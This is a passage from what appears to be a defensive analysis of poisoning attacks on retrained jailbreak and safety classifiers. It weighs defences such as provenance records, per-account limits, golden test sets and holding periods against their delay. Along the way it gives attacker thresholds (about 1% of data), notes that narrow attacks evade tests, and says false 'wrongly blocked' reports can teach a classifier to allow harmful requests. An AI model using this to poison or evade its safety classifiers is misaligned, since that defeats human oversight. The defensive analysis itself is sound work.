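*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) derives mathematical limits on gradual poisoning of a simple detector. The detector represents each item as a point and raises an alarm if the point is more than a fixed distance from the centre of the training data. Each accepted item moves the centre a little. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular harmful item submits items that fall just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the harmful item, and the centre gradually moves towards it.

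If the attacker supplies all the new data and the detector has a memory of *n* points, then *i* attack points move the centre by

*i* ÷ *n* radii.

If the detector never forgets anything, the same *i* points move it by at most

ln(1 + *i* ÷ *n*) radii,

where *n* is now the number of points it started with. For *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs this many points:

| Shift in the centre | Memory of 1,000 points | Never forgets |
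|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | About 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | About 6,400 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | About 147,000 |

Keeping old data therefore makes the detector much harder for attackers to shift, but slower to adapt to genuine changes. Any poisoned examples also stay in the training data unless someone removes them.

The attacker's position is much worse when ordinary traffic keeps arriving too. If the attacker supplies a share *v* of the data, the expected shift never exceeds

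*v* ÷ (1 − *v*) radii,

however long the attack continues. A 5% share gives a limit of about 0.05 radii, and a 50% share gives a limit of 1. Ordinary items keep pulling the centre back, and eventually this balances the attacker's push.

Kloft and Laskov applied the formula to real web requests and 20 real exploits. An attacker would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on how far the exploit was from normal requests. For the most distant exploit, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, which fits the predicted 15.2%.

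The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept ordinary items. If the boundary moves far enough to exclude some of them, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises and the centre moves faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend stopping updates when the false positive rate gets too high. In their tests, 0.5% was a reasonable threshold.

An attacker needed at least 5% of the data against the centroid detector, but only 1% of the emails to cripple SpamBayes. Every ordinary item helps correct the detector's one centre. SpamBayes scores each word separately, and ordinary mail does little to correct the score of a word it rarely contains. A safety classifier also learns many patterns, so the SpamBayes result is probably the better guide to its risk. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that corrupting about 1% of a rapidly retrained jailbreak classifier's training data caused large errors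 in both directions.

### What the defences cost in delay

Several checks can protect a feedback channel, and most of them add little to the exposure window. Apart from Sangfor's two hours, the times below are rough estimates:

| Defence | Added delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | About 2 hours at Sangfor | A correctly labelled example can still mislead the classifier |
| Source records | Almost none | They help only once somebody suspects a source |
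| Limits per account | None | Attackers can open or buy more accounts |
| Trusted test set | Minutes to hours | It may not cover the subject under attack |
| Rejecting examples that do damage | Hours to days | Narrow attacks may do no visible damage |
| Holding period | Its full length | It helps only if new evidence arrives |
| Rebuilding from a clean base | Hours | Somebody has to find the bad examples first |

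Ming and colleagues list the need for human confirmation as a limitation of Sangfor's otherwise automated updates, but they keep it because it ensures the starting examples are clean and makes the system hard to poison. The check takes little work because staff do it early, when there may be only 30 examples to read instead of the 4,000 that the system later writes. Removing it would shorten a 16-to-24-hour update by at most two hours.

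A source record lists who supplied an example, through which channel and when, who confirmed it, and which releases were trained on it. If staff discover three months later that an account belonged to an attacker, they can find everything it contributed. Without the record, they might have to discard a whole month's reports.

Limits per account stop one person from supplying a large part of the training data. For a given limit,

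accounts needed = share of the data × number of examples ÷ limit per account.

If the training set has 3,000 harmful examples and each account can supply at most 3, an attacker needs 10 accounts to supply 1% of them, or 30 examples. A limit of 1 would raise that to 30 accounts. A determined attacker could easily get either number. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who used programs to create thousands of accounts and had human helpers complete the tests meant to stop them. Bursztein adds that limits on accounts and internet addresses helped create a black market in both.

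Strict limits also discard legitimate examples. A limit of three per participant would have kept at most 1,017 examples from Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, which had 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Bursztein suggests giving less weight to each additional example from the same user. If the second counts for a half, the third for a third and so on, 30 examples from one account count for about 4. The same 30 spread evenly over ten accounts count for about 18, so this method still needs a way to recognise linked accounts. A company could also reserve full weight for accounts with a long history or a verified owner, which are harder to obtain in bulk.

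Bursztein also recommends a "golden" test set of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier has to handle correctly before release. Outsiders must not be able to add to this set, or an attacker could poison the test along with the training data. Even a clean set can miss a narrow attack. If a subject makes up one request in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 ordinary requests will contain about one on that subject, so a classifier that had learned to block the whole subject might make only one extra mistake on the test.

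Nelson and colleagues tested each email separately, using a method they called Reject On Negative Impact. They trained a small filter on 20 emails, with and without the suspect email, then compared the two versions on 50 others. They repeated this five times with different emails and rejected the suspect if it worsened the filter's results too much on average. In a preliminary test, the method caught all of the attack emails with huge vocabularies and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It couldn't distinguish the narrow attacks from ordinary spam, because they damage the filtering of only a future email that isn't in the test.

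The method is quick for a small spam filter but slow for a language model. Sangfor's training takes about 6 hours, so testing 30 examples one at a time at full scale would take 180 hours. Testing them in groups by source, or on a much smaller model, would be faster but might miss some of the damage.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting SpamBayes's thresholds after poisoning. The filter then stopped marking good email as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training emails.

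Sangfor rebuilds its classifier from a clean base for every update, so once staff have taken bad examples out of the data, the next update removes what the classifier learned from them. A company that normally makes small updates to its current classifier would have to wait for a full training run to get the same result.

### When waiting is worth it

A holding period has the greatest drawback of these defences because it delays honest examples as much as planted ones. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably before training on it. For reports about an AI model, a longer hold gives staff time to notice that 40 similar reports came from accounts created on the same day, or that other users contradict them.

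A five-day holding period that starts when the labels are ready adds five days to every exposure window. In the earlier example with weekly retraining, the mean window would rise from 21.5 to 26.5 days, which cancels almost half the benefit of moving from monthly to weekly retraining. If the hold instead starts when a report arrives, it can overlap with labelling, so a report that needs a week of expert review would wait no longer than before.

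The hold is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × *M* > *H* × *h*,

where *p* is the chance that an update contains poisoned examples that the other checks missed, *q* is the chance that waiting reveals them, *M* is the harm from releasing the poisoned classifier, *H* is the length of the hold in days, and *h* is the daily harm from the attack that is waiting for a fix. Suppose *q* is 50%, *M* is $200,000 and the hold lasts five days:

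| Attack waiting for a fix | Daily harm | Cost of the hold | Hold is worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1,000 | $5,000 | 5% |
| Ordinary, with a stopgap blocking three-quarters of uses | $250 | $1,250 | 1.25% |
| Severe | $10,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| Severe, with the same stopgap | $2,500 | $12,500 | 12.5% |

These figures are invented, and a company will rarely know *p*, but the table shows that a stopgap lowers the probability of poisoning needed to justify holding back a fix. For a severe attack, poisoning must be more likely than not if there is no stopgap, while a well-founded suspicion could be enough if there is one.

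The formula also assumes that harm occurs at a constant rate. If uses of a published jailbreak double every three days, a five-day delay roughly triples the total number of successes, so holding back the fix is usually a mistake. Staff can instead read the examples closely, leave out any they can't trace to a trusted source, and train on the rest.

The company can hold different examples for different lengths of time. Attacks found by its own red team can go straight into training, while reports from new accounts wait. If trusted examples are enough to fix four attacks in five, a five-day hold on the other examples adds an average of only one day to the exposure window. Reports that the classifier wrongly blocked something can wait even longer, because delaying them frustrates some users but doesn't keep a known attack open. False reports of this kind are also an obvious way to teach a classifier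 to allow harmful requests.

A stopgap can sometimes use examples that are still on hold, because staff can delete a pattern rule or stored example in minutes. A trained classifier keeps what it has learned until the next release. But a stopgap that accepts reports automatically is also a feedback channel, so a false report could make it block harmless requests immediately.
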